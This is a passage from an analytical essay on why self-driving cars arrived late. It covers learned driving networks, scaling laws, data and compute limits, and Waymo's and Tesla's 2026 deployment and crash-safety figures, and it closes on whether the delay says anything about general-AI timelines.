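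| The systems of the 2010s used too little of it | Cars improve markedly once networks replace hand-written rules, and companies that relied on learning from the start do best |
| The networks were too small | Larger networks drive better, and the car's computer limits their size |
| Learning from real roads is slow and costly | Progress depends on how much useful driving a company can collect or simulate |
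| The obstacles were cost, law, public trust and the pandemic | Cars can drive alone well before companies put them into service |

The explanations overlap. Slow learning on real roads, for instance, matters mainly because deep learning needs so many examples. A method that generalized as well as a teenager does would need only a few dozen hours of practice.

### Which parts were learned

In April 2016, a few months before Ford promised its robotaxi, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described an Nvidia network that turned images from one front camera directly into steering commands. The network learned from about 72 hours of human driving, with the driver's steering as the only label. It learned to detect the edges of the road even though nobody had labeled them. It had 250,000 parameters, less than half of one percent of AlexNet's, and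 processed 30 images a second on a computer in the car.

On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulations, a human had to take over about every five minutes. The 98% figure excluded lane changes and turns from one road onto another, and the network didn't control the car's speed.

Nvidia showed a later version to the public in Las Vegas in January 2017. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) recount in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that the team had trained it on the demonstration course during a rainy spell. When the sun came out, the car drove worse, and when the fencing and banners around the course changed, it failed to stay in its lane. The team quickly retrained it with new recordings, and it then drove hundreds of passengers without trouble. This is good evidence that the network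 generalized poorly, but also that more data could fix a particular failure. By 2020 the best version could steer for about 500 kilometers of highway between human takeovers, using one camera and no map.

Waymo tried something more ambitious in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), training a network to do the planning while existing software handled perception and control. The network received a simplified view from above, with the road, the traffic lights, the route and a box for each road user, and produced a path for the next two seconds. It learned from about 60 days of continuous driving by experts.

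Imitation alone wasn't enough, for two reasons. The first was that small errors accumulated. Experts rarely drift toward the curb, so the recordings contained few examples of how to recover. Once the network drifted a little, it was in a situation unlike its training data, so it made a larger error and drifted further. In 20 simulated tests that started the car off-center as it approached a curve, the version that only imitated experts never recovered.

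The other reason was that the network could learn to stop whenever the car was already slowing, without using the stop sign. Its input included the car's recent motion, and an expert who is about to stop at a sign is already slowing down. When the network drove by itself, no expert would begin to brake, so it would never stop. The researchers fixed this by hiding the past motion in half of the training examples.

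To teach the model to recover from errors, the researchers altered recorded drives by pushing the car up to half a meter off its path and turning it by up to 60 degrees. They also added penalties for hitting objects and leaving the road, because the experts' recordings contained no crashes to learn from. In 20 simulated attempts to pass a parked car, the version that only imitated experts hit it about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. The full version hit it in 10% of the attempts, some of which began too fast for any driver to avoid a collision.

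The full version drove a real minivan on Waymo's private test track, but Bansal and colleagues judged it "not yet fully competitive" with conventional planning software. Waymo's cars already used deep learning extensively for perception and prediction, and their planner combined machine learning with "explicit reasoning". Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) describes the bar for replacing that planner with a fully learned one as "incredibly high".

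Learned planning spread over the next few years. *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (Niendorf and Agon, 2021) reports that a learned planner became the default in 2021 on the San Francisco test cars of Lyft's former self-driving unit. *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (Electrek, 2024) reports that Tesla switched in January 2024, when version 12 of its driver-assistance software replaced more than 300,000 lines of code with one network trained on millions of video clips. Before then, Tesla used networks for vision, but programmers wrote the rules for controlling the car, including, according to Musk, one for roundabouts.

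Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three connected networks. One combines camera, lidar and radar readings for quick reactions. Another, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can signal that the car should turn around or take another street when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. The third uses their outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path.

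In end-to-end training, engineers train the three together, so an error in the path leads to adjustments back to the networks that read the sensors. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov notes in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the term describes how engineers train a system, not how many parts it has.

| System | Perception | Planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
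| Nvidia's steering network, 2016 | Learned, in one network with steering | Lane following only |
| ChauffeurNet, 2018 | Separate existing system | Learned |
| Waymo's cars on public roads, 2018 | Mostly learned | Part learned, part hand-written |
| Tesla before version 12 | Learned | Mostly hand-written |
| Tesla from version 12, on city streets | Learned, in one network with planning | Learned |
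| Waymo's cars, 2025 | Learned, trained together with planning | Learned, with a separate check on each path |

### Did more learning help?

Hand-written software loses information wherever one part passes its results to the next. In early systems, a programmer decided what to record about each vehicle, such as its type, speed and turn signal, and the planner never received anything else. For example, Brooks complained in 2019 that Tesla's software ignored brake lights. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. With end-to-end training, the system learns what information to pass on.

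It is also hard to write rules for every situation. Uber's designers made no allowance for jaywalkers, and one of the company's cars killed one in Tempe. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy says the company used to prefer separate, explicit parts because they were easier to debug, but found it very difficult to put human values into code.

Waymo and Tesla both moved toward learned planning despite disagreeing about nearly everything else, which is decent evidence that it works better. Other companies have moved more slowly. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) states that most self-driving systems still depend on engineered driving rules.

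But too little learning can't be the whole explanation. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix only two years after describing its planner as a mixture of learning and explicit reasoning, so a fully learned planner was probably not necessary. The British startup Wayve has trained a single network to do all the driving since 2017, and it was still preparing to commercialize its technology at the end of 2025. (Wayve had much less money than Waymo, so this is weak evidence against its method.)

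Tesla's switch is a better test because the company stayed the same and the cars changed little. Tesla's internal testers told Electrek that version 12 was smoother in some situations and "dumber" in others. In a test drive that Musk showed before the release, the car slowed at a stop sign but didn't stop completely, according to InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*. Many people do the same, so a network that learns from human drivers might well learn to do it too.

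Fortune (2024) concluded that Tesla no longer had to find the right method and that further progress would depend only on how fast it could train its network. Musk planned to spend $10 billion that year on AI training and on running the trained models. But at the start of 2026, two years after Tesla replaced its rules with a network, its taxis in Austin still had an employee in the front seat. The network may have improved a great deal in that time, but the switch didn't quickly produce a driverless car.

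### Larger networks and more data

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether driving models improve with scale as predictably as language models do. The researchers, who worked at Waymo, used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers, about 300 times as much as ChauffeurNet was trained on.

Their models work much like language models, except that they predict small movements instead of words. Each model uses five seconds of history to predict how eight road users will move over the next eleven seconds, all at once. It receives a list of objects, lanes and traffic lights, not raw images. The team trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven levels of computing power. They measured each model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to what the road users actually did.

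The best loss at each level of computing power, *C*, followed a power law plus a constant:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *L*∞

Here *b* is negative, and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however much computing power the team used. Each tenfold increase in *C* therefore shrinks the rest of the loss by a fixed factor. To make the best use of extra computing power, the number of parameters should grow in proportion to *C*^0.63 and the number of training examples in proportion to *C*^0.44. With ten times the computing power, the ideal model has about 4.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples.

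The ideal driving model was also about 50 times smaller than the ideal language model for the same computing power, and needed much more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving takes less stored knowledge than language, and that a model needs a lot of driving data to see enough of the less common maneuvers, since most recorded driving is routine, such as going straight.

Better prediction doesn't always mean better driving. In Bansal and colleagues' ChauffeurNet experiments, the version that only imitated experts predicted their paths more accurately than the full version did, yet it drove far worse. A prediction test never makes the network deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. So in 2025 Baniodeh and colleagues also gave each model a route and let it drive in 30-second simulations, where some road users reacted to the car. Failures fell as computing power increased,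 in a pattern similar to the one for prediction. The results don't really conflict, because the ChauffeurNet experiments compared different ways of training, while Baniodeh and colleagues kept the method the same and changed only its scale.

This is good evidence against the idea that deep learning had reached its limit in driving, but it has some weaknesses. A simulated drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if it travelled much more or less distance than the human driver had. A model could therefore improve its score by imitating the driver's pace without becoming safer. The team also cautions that the experiments cover too small a range of computing power to establish a power law for driving failures.

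The constant *L*∞ could be a problem too. It may reflect how unpredictable people are, which no model can overcome, or it may come from limited data and the simplified list of objects. Ordinary driving dominates the average loss, so a steady improvement in it is little evidence that the model is getting better at handling a school bus or a flooded freeway. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding more rare scenarios to the training data brought significant gains, so the kind of miles a company collects may matter as much as the number.

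### What fits in a car

A chatbot user can wait a few seconds while a data center works on the answer. A car's driving software has to react within a fraction of a second, and it has to run on a computer in the car because a connection to a data center may be slow or fail.

ChauffeurNet took 160 milliseconds to plan a path on a data-center chip. At 25 miles per hour, a car moves about six feet in that time. Language models can be much slower because they produce their output one piece at a time, so longer answers take longer. In 2024 Waymo tested EMMA, a driving model built on Gemini that planned paths directly from camera images. According to Understanding AI, it handled complex scenes well but needed a lot of computing power and had poor spatial reasoning. Models of this kind can misjudge where an object is, or miss it entirely.

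Memory is another limit. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A car that used all of them ten times a second would have to move at least 3.5 terabytes per second. The largest model in Waymo's scaling study takes up less than a quarter of a gigabyte.

Power is a looser constraint, at least for an electric car. Tesla set a limit of about 100 watts for the driving computer it introduced in 2019. Suppose a car with a 55-kilowatt-hour battery can drive for ten hours. It then uses 5.5 kilowatts on average, including 100 watts for the computer. A computer that drew ten times as much power would shorten the car's range by about 14%, and one that drew a hundred times as much would shorten it by nearly two-thirds. So a carmaker could accept perhaps ten times the power, with some added expense and cooling, but not a hundred times.

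These limits matter less for planning than for general knowledge. If the ideal planning model is as small as the scaling study suggests, a car can run it, and most of the extra computing power goes into training, which happens in a data center. But models learn general knowledge, such as what a burning vehicle is or what a police officer probably wants, from huge amounts of text and images, and the models that have learned it tend to be large. In the 2010s, a more powerful chip wouldn't have helped much with this, because nobody yet had such a model to run on it.

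Waymo now gets around part of the problem through distillation, in which engineers train a small "student" network to reproduce the output of a large "teacher". The teachers are too big to run in the car, but the company says students trained this way improve more with scale.

### The price of practice

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that driving took so much longer than chess or Go partly because practicing driving is slow and expensive. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or more than 1,300 a second. A computer can make a move at almost no cost, and a simple rule determines who won. A network that learns very inefficiently can still outplay any person after enough games.

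Waymo was providing 150,000 trips a week in early 2025. At that rate, 44 million taxi rides would take more than five and a half years. Each ride also needs a car, and a serious mistake can kill someone. There is also no simple rule for scoring a ride, since a car that never hits anything may still block an ambulance.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that simulation, the obvious answer, is only as good as its model of reality, and a good model of reality is much of what the car has to learn. The rules of Go fit on a page, whereas a traffic simulator has to reproduce how a cyclist reacts when a car edges forward. In 2018 Waymo gave this difficulty as its reason for not using reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, in the ChauffeurNet work. It now uses reinforcement learning to train its driving software in simulators built on deep learning.

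Driving systems can now practice more easily, but only after years of collecting data on real roads. Waymo says it used to rely on recordings of people driving, and that it now has far more driverless miles than recorded human ones. It considers the driverless miles irreplaceable, though it has an interest in saying so because it has more of them than its American rivals. If Waymo is right, companies in the 2010s needed driverless cars to collect the data required to build them.

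Data from watching other drivers is cheaper to collect but less useful. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models without the recorded paths of Waymo's own cars and found that ten miles of observing other road users were as useful as two or three miles of those paths.

Tesla is the hardest case for the view that data was the main obstacle. Elluswamy said in 2025 that its customers' cars could supply 500 years of driving data every day. At that rate, Tesla could collect as much driving as Waymo used in its scaling study in about two and a half hours. Yet Waymo's cars were driving without a person years before Tesla's. Most of Tesla's data is boring, as Elluswamy added, and nearly all of it comes from cars with a person responsible for the driving. Tesla also relies on cameras and a fairly cheap computer, which makes the task harder. Its experience shows that a lot of ordinary driving data isn't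 enough, but it doesn't rule out that the right data would have helped.

### Cost, law, trust and the pandemic

Obstacles outside the technology explain the slow spread of driverless taxis after 2020 better than they explain the earlier missed dates. Arizona regulated testing so lightly that the NTSB criticized the state, but Waymo's cars still had safety drivers when the company launched its service there in December 2018. If the law had been the main obstacle, Arizona should have had driverless taxis by then. The pandemic can't explain the delay either, because it began more than a year later.

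Once driverless cars were carrying the public in Phoenix, money and trust became more important obstacles, as Argo and Cruise found. Karpathy told Patel in 2025 that Waymo had few cars mainly because they weren't yet economical. But both obstacles depend partly on the technology. A car that needs lidar, a detailed map and remote staff costs more to run, and regulators and the public have good reason to distrust one that behaves strangely in an emergency.

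### A failed test, or one not yet run?

In the 2010s, deep learning made perception much better, though not good enough to be trusted without help from other sensors and maps. Imitating human drivers failed as a complete method of planning, at least with 60 days of data. Waymo's later use of simulated trial and error suggests that a larger dataset alone would not have been enough.

The industry had not yet seriously tested a system that learned both perception and planning from decades' worth of driving, practiced in realistic simulators and drew on general knowledge from text and images. The data, simulators and large models this required were mostly unavailable. The missed dates of 2017 to 2021 are weak evidence about what such a system can do, but strong evidence that executives were wrong to assume their existing methods would be enough.

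Even Waymo's current cars are only a partial test of deep learning, because they also depend on lidar, detailed maps, remote staff and a separate check on every path. Dolgov calls a single network "wildly inadequate" for safe driverless service at scale. One reason is that a company has to both make its cars safe and show that they are, and engineers can test separate parts more easily than one large network.

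This help makes it hard to give deep learning full credit for Waymo's success, but it doesn't prove that the learned parts work badly. Airliners carry backup systems because even rare failures can do so much harm, and the same reasoning applies to driverless cars. Poor generalization remains the most worrying of the five explanations. Waymo's trouble with school buses continued after a software update meant to fix it, even though the cars had far more data and much better networks than anyone had in 2016.

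## How far has driverless driving come by December 2026?

Waymo's driverless service stayed tiny for more than two years after it opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The table shows how far its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel.

| Period | Driverless miles |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 74,000 |
| 2022 | 524,000 |
| 2023 | 9.1 million |
| 2024 | 40 million |
| 2025 | about 120 million |
| January to June 2026 | about 100 million |

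*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives the company's own figures for the years up to 2024. The last two rows are differences between running totals. The total was 170.7 million miles by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and more than 270 million by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo.

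In the first half of 2026, the fleet drove about 3.8 million miles a week, five times its average for 2024. At that pace, an event that occurs once in 100 million miles happens about twice a year, compared with once every two and a half years at the 2024 pace.

### Rides, cars and cities

Waymo provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. The number grew fivefold in the first eleven months and doubled in the next eleven. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that the company expects to pass a million a week by the end of 2026. It will probably miss this target, since Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* still put the figure at "upwards of a half-million" in October.

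Waymo's fleet has grown faster than its number of rides. Waymo had about 1,500 cars when it published *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) in May of that year, and each provided about 24 paid rides a day. By October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars, each providing roughly 18 rides a day. The comparison is rough because some cars are always in the workshop or waiting for a new city to open. At 18 rides a day, Waymo would need about 8,000 cars to provide a million rides a week. It reportedly planned to have that many by the end of the year, and 20,000 by the end of 2027. To reach 8,000 on time, it would have had to add 4,000 cars in about ten weeks, after taking seventeen months to add the previous 2,500.

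In February 2026, Waymo operated in six metropolitan areas and said it was preparing to offer rides in more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo (Waymo, 2026). By Herger's count in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), it operated in 13 metropolitan areas on September 1, the day Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened. Waymo listed 15 US cities by the end of October, according to *The Alphabet division that houses Waymo brought in $372 million last quarter* (Hong, 2026). Semafor's *Robotaxi firms eye global expansion* (2026) had reported that London could open as soon as September, but in October Waymo was still only testing in London and Tokyo.

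Waymo often opens a city in stages. It had already carried passengers in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa when it announced on October 14 that anyone there could download the app and hail a ride (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it expanded its territory by nearly 250 square miles across five areas, including Los Angeles and Nashville (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

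### A slow summer in California

California is Waymo's largest market, and the state's Public Utilities Commission publishes detailed quarterly figures on the company's service there. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo provided 4.08 million driverless rides in the state in the third quarter of 2026, 3% fewer than in the second. It averaged about 288,000 rides a week in July and August, down from 315,000 in June. September was its busiest month ever in the state, with about 357,000 rides a week, 50% more than a year earlier. But this was 8% above the best weekly figure in April, so growth since the spring has been modest.

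The weak summer coincided with a pause in freeway driving. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May and began returning them at the end of July, probably because of the fault behind its June recall, which could send cars into closed construction zones on freeways. Some trips across Los Angeles take far longer on ordinary streets, so some passengers presumably found another way to travel. The average ride rose from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 miles in the third, though Hubbard thinks a larger service area and airport trips may also have lengthened rides.

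The pause shows how a Level 4 service can deal with a weakness. Waymo removed freeways from the operational design domain and kept the rest of the service running. A company selling private cars would find this harder because its customers expect to use freeways.

Waymo's cars also drove much more without passengers. Their total distance in California rose by 18% in the third quarter, to 33.3 million miles, while rides fell. The cars had no rider for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. Hubbard suggests that Waymo had added cars faster than customers, was moving cars into new territory, or had distributed its cars poorly while freeways were only partly open. The fall in rides per car best fits the first explanation, but all three could be true.

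### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Most comparisons with human drivers come from Waymo itself. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles. People don't report all their crashes to the police, so the researchers added an estimate of the unreported ones to the human total. They also compared crashes that people are more likely to report, such as those that set off an airbag. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that, of the eleven types of crash Kusano and colleagues studied, collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most.

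Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, provide an independent check in a preprint. They removed minor incidents from the driverless record instead of estimating how many human crashes were missing. Until 2025, driverless companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, even a scraped undercarriage. The researchers read the companies' accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police.

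The researchers started with 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024, involving Waymo, Cruise and others. They excluded incidents that weren't really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. Of the 736 that remained, they judged that people might have reported 159, and 64 of these involved a Waymo with no driver.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver over this period, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, not counting freeways, where driverless Waymos didn't yet operate. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

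Waymo did a third of its driving in San Francisco, where the human crash rate is lowest, while most of the human driving was in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Reweighting the human rate to match Waymo's mix of cities lowers it to 3.84 and reduces Waymo's advantage only from 68% to 67%.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Result for Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance claims, published by Waymo (2024) | 25.3 million | Claims against drivers in the same areas | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
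| Kusano and colleagues, Waymo (2025) | 56.7 million | Police reports plus an estimate of unreported crashes | Largest reduction at intersections |
| Teoh and colleagues, IIHS (2026) | 50 million | Police reports | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |
| Waymo (September 2026) | 270 million | Company's own benchmark | 82% fewer crashes with injuries |

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarizes the insurance study, which has the advantage of not depending on police reports. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's latest claim, that its cars had 841 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had. This implies about 185 crashes, compared with the roughly 1,026 Waymo expected from human drivers. Per million miles, both numbers are about two and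 a half times those in the IIHS study, probably because Waymo counts more minor injuries. It is reassuring that such different ways of counting give almost the same percentage.

Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, although this figure is too uncertain to rule out no difference. The evidence therefore doesn't support the concern, at least for Waymo, that cautious cars brake so abruptly that other drivers run into them. Jang, who studied every company that reports to the federal regulator, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, about eight driverless cars were hit from behind for every one that hit the vehicle ahead.

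### Weaknesses in the safety evidence

The injury figures look better than they should because many driverless cars are empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody aboard. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone.

The IIHS data allow a rough correction for empty cars. Of the 33 occupied Waymos, 15 were in crashes with a known or possible injury. If all 64 Waymos had been occupied and the same share had been in such crashes, there would have been about 29, or 0.58 per million miles. The human rate, counted the same way, is 1.71, so Waymo's would still be about two-thirds lower. Empty cars can therefore explain why Waymo's injury figure is better than its overall crash figure, but not why it crashes less.

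The companies also write the crash accounts that researchers use. Jang had a language model read these accounts and told it to judge which vehicle hit the other only from where they touched. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven. It had apparently followed the companies' descriptions instead. People may be less easily influenced by those descriptions than a language model is, but the IIHS researchers relied on the same kind of account, and nearly all of theirs had parts blacked out.

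Waymo's cars and the human drivers also used different roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. This probably reflects where Waymo drove, and slower crashes hurt fewer people. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating that average doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person.

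These results are weak evidence about deaths. The IIHS data on driverless cars included no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one over the same 50 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's current total is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

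The independent evidence is also getting old. Waymo has driven more than 80% of its driverless miles since the IIHS data ended, in more cities and partly on freeways. The newer figures are encouraging. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second. The third-quarter rate was 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact however slight, which is the lowest in the seven quarters for which Hubbard has figures. In Los Angeles, crashes tripled as the fleet expanded, but the rate per mile fell (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*).

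### Dangerous driving that causes no crash

These crash rates don't include cases where a Waymo holds up an ambulance, or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. So the crash record can be good while the cars keep making mistakes that will eventually hurt someone.

Federal agencies have paid considerable attention to such mistakes. Waymo's recalls covered how its cars might behave around school buses, on flooded roads and in freeway construction zones, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The NTSB is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

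But regulators can't easily tell whether driverless cars as a group are becoming safer. Companies have to report crashes to the federal government, but not how far their cars drive, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for researchers to calculate a crash rate. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage every month, broken down by place and by whether anyone was supervising.

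### Tesla and the Chinese companies

Tesla started its Austin service in 2025 with an employee in the front seat of every taxi. Its first robotaxi safety report counts miles driven without a safety monitor from January 22, 2026. By October 18, its Dallas cars had driven 608,130 miles without a monitor, second only to its Austin cars, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

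Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026 and in Dallas in November. Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that Tesla also serves Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami with its ordinary Model Y. Drivers still supervise Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Tesla has overtaken Waymo in the number of driverless vehicles registered in Texas. On November 17, Tesla had 1,507, including 773 Cybercabs, while Waymo had 1,321. Nine days later, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs (Hale 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). But a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers, and riders had logged only 518 of the Cybercabs.

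Tesla is much further behind in distance driven. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that Tesla's taxis had driven one million miles without supervision by the time the Cybercab launched. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about two days. A million miles is too few to show whether Tesla's cars are safe, since human drivers would have only about four police-reported crashes over that distance.

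Still, Tesla's progress weakens one explanation for the long delay. If its cars prove as safe as Waymo's, companies will have less reason to think that a driverless taxi needs lidar. There isn't yet enough evidence to say whether they are as safe.

In May 2025, Baidu was already operating without drivers in more than ten cities in China, while Waymo served fewer than half as many. Semafor describes two other Chinese companies, WeRide and Pony.ai, as serious competitors to Waymo that are expanding abroad. The American studies use only US crash reports, so they can't show how safe the Chinese services are.

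### Who is paying for this?

Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of a division called Other Bets, which also includes internet services and other businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, the division had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, according to Hong. The division's revenue grew by only 8% in a year when Waymo's California rides grew by 53%, so either Waymo brings in a small part of that revenue or another business shrank.

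The loss is large for a taxi company but small next to Alphabet's total operating income that quarter, which was $40.6 billion. Waymo has also raised money from outsiders. Investors put in $16 billion in February at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October the company took out its first loan, for $5 billion.

The lenders and investors evidently expect the service to make money eventually, but Waymo now earns nothing on nearly half of its California miles. Those miles still use electricity, wear out the cars and occasionally require help from a person. If Waymo finds passengers for more of them, its costs per ride will fall without any improvement in the driving. Adding cars will make this harder unless demand grows too.

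### Does a taxi with remote help count?

Brooks doesn't accept that Waymo's taxis have met his standard, partly because remote staff help them, and Karpathy says companies have moved the person out of sight. Waymo wrote in February that it was no longer "proving a concept" but "scaling a commercial reality". Christiano's bets were about whether the public could use the service, so for that purpose a car with nobody in the front seats counts as a driverless taxi, even if remote staff help it.

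According to the California figures, remote staff helped cars at 161,824 stops in the third quarter. That is about 1,760 stops a day, or one every 206 miles. If the stops were spread evenly over all the driving, about one passenger in 48 would have experienced one.

If each stop takes a remote assistant three minutes, assistants spend about 88 hours a day helping California's cars. If the cars average 20 miles per hour, they spend about 18,000 hours a day on the road, and each of those hours would otherwise require a safety driver. On these assumptions, remote assistants work about half of one percent as many hours as safety drivers would. Even if the stops took ten times as long, the cars would still need less than 10% of the labor.

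This is strong evidence against the idea that Waymo has merely moved its drivers to an office. But it doesn't fully answer Brooks's objection, because he asks whether the car can do without people, and a car that needs someone every 206 miles can't. Counting hours also understates how much the help matters, because it tends to come in the situations that are hardest for the software, and many cars can need it at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. The cars needed help at the same rate per mile in the second and third quarters, so they didn't become more independent over the summer.

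The kind of remote help also matters. Federal crash data group remote assistance and remote driving together, and Teoh and colleagues want them separated. Stumpf writes that Waymo needs "teleoperators" to steer cars out of traffic jams. That would be remote driving if it were true. The incidents in Austin and San Francisco involved only remote assistance.

Karpathy's other point, that Waymo's fleet is small because of its costs, has held up less well. The fleet has grown since he said this in 2025, and Waymo reportedly wants five times as many cars by the end of 2027. But a company with rich enough owners can expand at a loss for years, so we can't tell whether the taxis cover their costs without separate accounts for Waymo.

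### Late or stalled?

Paid taxi rides with nobody at the wheel have arrived, but late. The service reached ten metropolitan areas about three years after the deadline in Christiano's original bets, and it has kept expanding. It still counts as having arrived despite being limited to certain areas, because Ford and Lyft also planned to begin with taxis in particular places.

In 2022, Argo closed and Waymo's cars drove only about half a million driverless miles. In 2024, they drove about 76 times as far. Calling the technology stalled would have seemed fair in 2022, but anyone who judged it by its use that year would have missed how close it was to rapid growth.

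Driverless taxis are still a very small part of traffic. In 2024, people drove about 85.7 billion miles off the freeways in the four urban areas where Waymo operated, more than 2,000 times as far as its driverless cars did. Waymo's pace in early 2026 would amount to about one mile in 430, even if all its driving were in those four areas. Zimmer forecast that most Lyft rides would be driverless by 2021, but that still hasn't happened, and we don't know when it will.

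Progress toward a private car that can go anywhere without a driver is still stalled. Musk had expected that by 2019 customers would be sleeping while their cars drove. IIHS wrote in July 2026 that such cars (Level 5) don't yet exist and that even Level 3 vehicles, which need a person ready to take over, are very rare.

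## Does the delay show that general AI is further off?

Several prominent researchers have used the trouble with driverless cars to argue that general AI or its effects are a long way off. Some think a general AI would have to be able to drive, so it can't arrive before machines can drive. Others think the trouble exposes a weakness in today's methods, or shows how slowly people hand dangerous work to machines.

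### If a general AI could drive

Brooks made the simplest argument in 2019. He argued that an AI with all the abilities of a person could drive a car, and that cars that can drive themselves anywhere are 30 to 50 years away, so such an AI must be at least that far away too.

The logic is valid. In reply to a reader, Brooks described general AI's abilities as "strictly a superset" of the ability to drive. If any machine that can do everything a person can do can also drive, the first such machine can't come before the first machine that drives. The probability of having general AI by a given year therefore can't be higher than the probability of having a Level 5 car by then.

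But this applies only to AI that can do everything a person can, and it doesn't show in what order the abilities will arrive. Suppose general AI requires a hundred abilities and driving comes last. AI could then have the other ninety-nine, including mathematics and programming, for years before anyone had a Level 5 car. If general AI means AI that can do most intellectual work, it may not need to drive at all, in which case the first premise fails.

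The second premise came from Chris Urmson, and Brooks took it as a forecast of Level 5. But in an interview that a reader cited, Urmson said that small deployments would come first and "then it's going to phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". That sounds like an estimate of how long driverless cars will take to spread once they exist. If so, it is weak evidence about when a machine will first be able to drive.

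Even on Brooks's reading, the range excludes less than he suggested. Counting from 2019, it runs from 2049 to 2069, which would rule out the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI. But Brooks also called a group of 18 experts "wildly optimistic" on average, even though their average date was around 2099, thirty years after the range ends. (Without Brooks's own answer of 2200, the average was about 2093.) He can call them optimistic only if he assumes that general AI is much harder than driving, which is why he described driving as "a very low bound".

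The second premise also partly assumes the conclusion. A forecast of 30 to 50 years assumes that human engineers will do most of the work. If someone built an AI in 2030 that could do engineering research as well as people, it might finish that work in a few years. Anyone who expects such an AI soon should therefore reject the forecast, and Brooks's argument gives them no independent reason to accept it.

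### Is driving an easy job?

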